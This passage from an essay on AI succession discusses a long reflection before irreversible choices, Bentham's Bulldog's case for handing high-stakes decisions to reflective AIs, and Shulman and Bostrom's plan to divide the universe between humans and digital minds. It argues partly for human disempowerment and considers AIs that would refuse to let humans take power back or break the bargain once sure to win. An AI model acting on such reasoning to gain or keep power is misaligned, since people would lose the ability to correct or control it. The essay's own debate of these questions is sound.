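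Waiting would leave both futures open without itself replacing anybody. Unlike CEV, it would rely on real people to do the thinking. They could change their minds, talk to anyone who disagreed and notice if something had gone wrong. If they eventually chose to give way to machines, they would have made that choice themselves rather than having a computer predict it.

But humanity could change a lot while it waited. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, so a million years would be more than three times our species' history. People might also improve their own brains to help them reflect, so a gradual transformation could be complete before they had decided whether to allow one. They could prevent it only by banning such improvements and accepting the kind of control over culture that Robin Hanson warned against.

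Even small risks also add up over a long wait. With a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, humanity would have to reduce the yearly risk to about one in ten million.

Someone would also have to make everyone wait. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker asks how humanity could begin a long reflection, whether it could keep it going, and whether people would really discover the best future that way. Keeping it going looks especially hard in the case of succession, because a single company could end the reflection for everyone by building successors and sending them to the stars. The authorities would need to be able to stop any such project, anywhere, for thousands of years.

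A world government with that much power might never admit that the reflection was over, since it would then lose its reason to exist. People could require each generation to vote on whether to continue. But 10,000 years is about 400 generations, and if each had a 1 per cent chance of voting to stop, the chance that all of them would vote to continue would be about 2 per cent. The easier it is for people to end the arrangement, the less likely it is to last as long as its supporters hope.

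An AI might be a more reliable guard, but humans would then have handed it some of their power before deciding whether they should. They would still be handing over much less than if they let the AI decide what is good. The AI would also need to know which steps count as irreversible. Settling another galaxy clearly would, and creating a conscious machine might too, because nobody could undo it without killing someone.

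A superintelligent AI could also shorten the wait. Simulating the thinking that people would have done over thousands of years would be extrapolation again, with the same chance of error. If the AI advised living people instead, they might progress quickly, but they would have to trust that it was informing them and not just persuading them.

### Handing the decision to reflective machines

Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger, doubts that people would act on the right answers even if they had them. In 2026 he wrote a guest post for Forethought, a research organization, on handing high-stakes decisions to reflective AIs. He worries most that AIs might lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century. Nearly every past society persecuted somebody, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no terrible moral mistakes. The introduction to *Will MacAskill on why AI character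 matters even more than you think* (2026), an interview with one of the proposers of the long reflection, describes a similar risk of building in errors that we can't yet see.

He argues that the machines could be better than us in three ways. Designers can aim for virtue, which evolution did not do. Superintelligent AIs would better understand difficult problems, such as how to divide space without wasting it in a race. And they could decide fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

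He also guesses that a compromise among reasonable moral views would be worth less than a tenth as much as a future run according to the right values, and that a future nobody steered towards any moral aim would be worth less than a tenth as much as the compromise. He expects continued human control to produce the unsteered future, which would have less than 1 per cent of the value available. He thinks taking the AIs' advice would not be enough, because people tend to ignore moral conclusions they dislike. For instance, few would do much for wild animals even if a superintelligence told them that the animals' suffering mattered enormously. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

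An obvious objection is that this would itself be a form of succession. Humans would survive but would hand over power, including the power to decide whether humans should exist. Bentham's Bulldog hardly disputes this. He writes that the best future "involves us being disempowered in some sense", and in a footnote he sides with Faggella in favour of a worthy successor. But he thinks it could happen within the liberal tradition, because conscious AIs with ordinary political rights would soon greatly outnumber humans and make nearly all the decisions. He also points out that people in a democracy already hand power to their representatives. Voters can dismiss them, though, and it is much less clear that humans could dismiss a superintelligence.

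Whether humanity would survive the handover depends on what the AIs concluded. If there are moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to follow them, so they might make hedonium for the same reasons as Bostrom's AI. If there are none, he wants a parliament that represents the theories people would accept on reflection. In his example, half the seats go to the total view, 30 per cent to a person-affecting view, and 20 per cent to a critical-level view, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some threshold. The person-affecting members would protect only the people now alive. All three theories are about well-being, so this parliament would have no members who valued humanity for its own sake, as Cohen and Frick do, though a real parliament might well have some.

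Bentham's Bulldog would like humans to have some legal process for taking power back after an early handover. He also questions whether leaving humans in charge is any less risky, since they could lock in bad institutions too, and power could later pass in either direction. But power would pass much more easily from humans to machines than back. People who control weaker machines can hand over power whenever they like, but once they had given up the courts, the economy and the police, they could get them back only if the machines cooperated.

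His comparison with chess makes this harder, because if a human veto would lead to terrible mistakes, virtuous AIs would have a moral reason not to let humans take charge again. An ordinary vote would not help, because by Bostrom's estimate there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. The handover would stay reversible only if the AIs cared about keeping it reversible. They might. Bentham's Bulldog wants engineers to train them to worry about lock-in, and says existing models already seem more concerned about it than most people. But the engineers would have to get this training right before the handover, because they could not correct it afterwards.

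### Sharing the universe

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a deal in which humans would keep the solar system and AIs would use the rest of the universe for whatever was most valuable. Shulman and Bostrom explain why such a division could suit nearly everyone. They compare a split that gives humans 0.01 per cent with giving everything to humans or everything to "super-beneficiaries", their less pejorative term for utility monsters.

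Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. They might think thousands of times faster than we do, and so have thousands of years of experience in one year. Engineers might give them pleasures as intense as our worst pains. Evolution selected less strongly for such pleasures in us, because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments but can't gain nearly as much from a single meal. Digital minds might also need less energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

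On the total view, the divided universe is about 99.99 per cent as good as one in which the super-beneficiaries get everything. Shulman and Bostrom think that for ordinary humans it might be more than 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would create so much wealth that even a tiny share would be vast. Ten times as much land would not make most people's lives ten times better, but on the total view, ten times as many stars could support ten times as many happy minds. Each side can therefore give up what it values least. An exchange like this, in which people with different moral views each get a result they consider better, is called a moral trade.

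Suppose the two sides would otherwise fight, and the loser gets nothing. On these figures, the humans should prefer to share unless they are more than 90 per cent sure of winning, and their opponents unless they are more than 99.99 per cent sure. They can't both be right to be so confident. As long as the outcome is really in doubt, at least one side has a strong reason to offer a deal, and usually both do.

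Shulman and Bostrom think it would be much harder to keep the bargain afterwards. Once the machines were certain to win, they would no longer need to share. Even without a fight, ordinary principles of fairness could ruin the humans. If everyone had a right to an equal basic income, and digital minds could copy themselves in minutes, the payments would soon fall below what a human needs to stay alive. With equal votes, digital minds could also outvote humans and change the law.

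The rules would therefore have to limit copying, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that this need not be unfair. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict it. If people could copy themselves before an election, they might have to share a single vote with their copies. Applying the same rules to machines would not be discrimination.

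Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the human share and would design later generations to want the same. This resembles Moravec's plan for contented robot servants and raises the same doubt about designing someone to accept an arrangement that benefits you. But unlike servants, these minds would have most of the universe and could pursue their own projects, and their designers would have to give them some preferences in any case. Shulman and Bostrom compare the humans these minds would support to minorities we already think it acceptable to protect at some expense, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

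A division like this would lead to humanity's replacement only if the bargain failed, or if the people living on the human share chose to give way, which they would remain free to do later. But the other part of the bargain would be very hard to reverse, because nobody could easily recall minds that had set off for distant galaxies, and destroying them would be a massacre if they were conscious. If they turned out to feel nothing, most of the universe would have been wasted. People could reduce this danger by agreeing on the shares now and waiting to settle the most distant galaxies until they understood consciousness better. Those galaxies would take a very long time to reach anyway.

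### Where sharing fails

Someone who wants every resource has no moral reason to share if they are sure to win. A strict believer in the total view could think this way, as Haggstrom's calculation shows. People who want to keep a share would therefore be wise to secure it while the outcome is still uncertain, rather than rely on the winner's generosity.

A larger universe does not help when one group thinks it wrong for another to exist at all. A member of Grace's reading group suggests that some moralities "can't coexist, even in different galaxies". One group might value a life of noble struggle, with more suffering than happiness. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering would object to that life wherever people lived it. The anti-natalist AI that D'Alessandro fears would object even to a small human preserve, because people there would keep having children.

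The same reader considers a rule like Cederborg's but stricter, under which you could object to my suffering only if I objected to it too. This would protect the people who wanted to struggle and the families in the preserve. But it could leave some victims with no one to defend them. If somebody built machines to suffer and to approve of their suffering, everyone else would have to ignore it.

The two sides could settle some of these disputes by trading limits on how each uses its share. For example, the largest total of well-being might come from huge numbers of lives barely worth living. Believers in a critical level would consider a galaxy full of such lives worse than an empty one, and Bentham's Bulldog admits that it might horrify most people. The two sides could agree on fewer and happier lives, which would reduce total well-being, but by much less than a war would. Both could also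 agree not to create minds in terrible pain. Shulman and Bostrom note that humanity can thrive without such minds, and that many moral views consider it extremely important to avoid them.

These bargains work only between people who can accept some version of each other's future. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to have a child, or always wrong to create an artificial mind, would not be satisfied by any share or limit. Whether the other side survived would then depend on who had more power.
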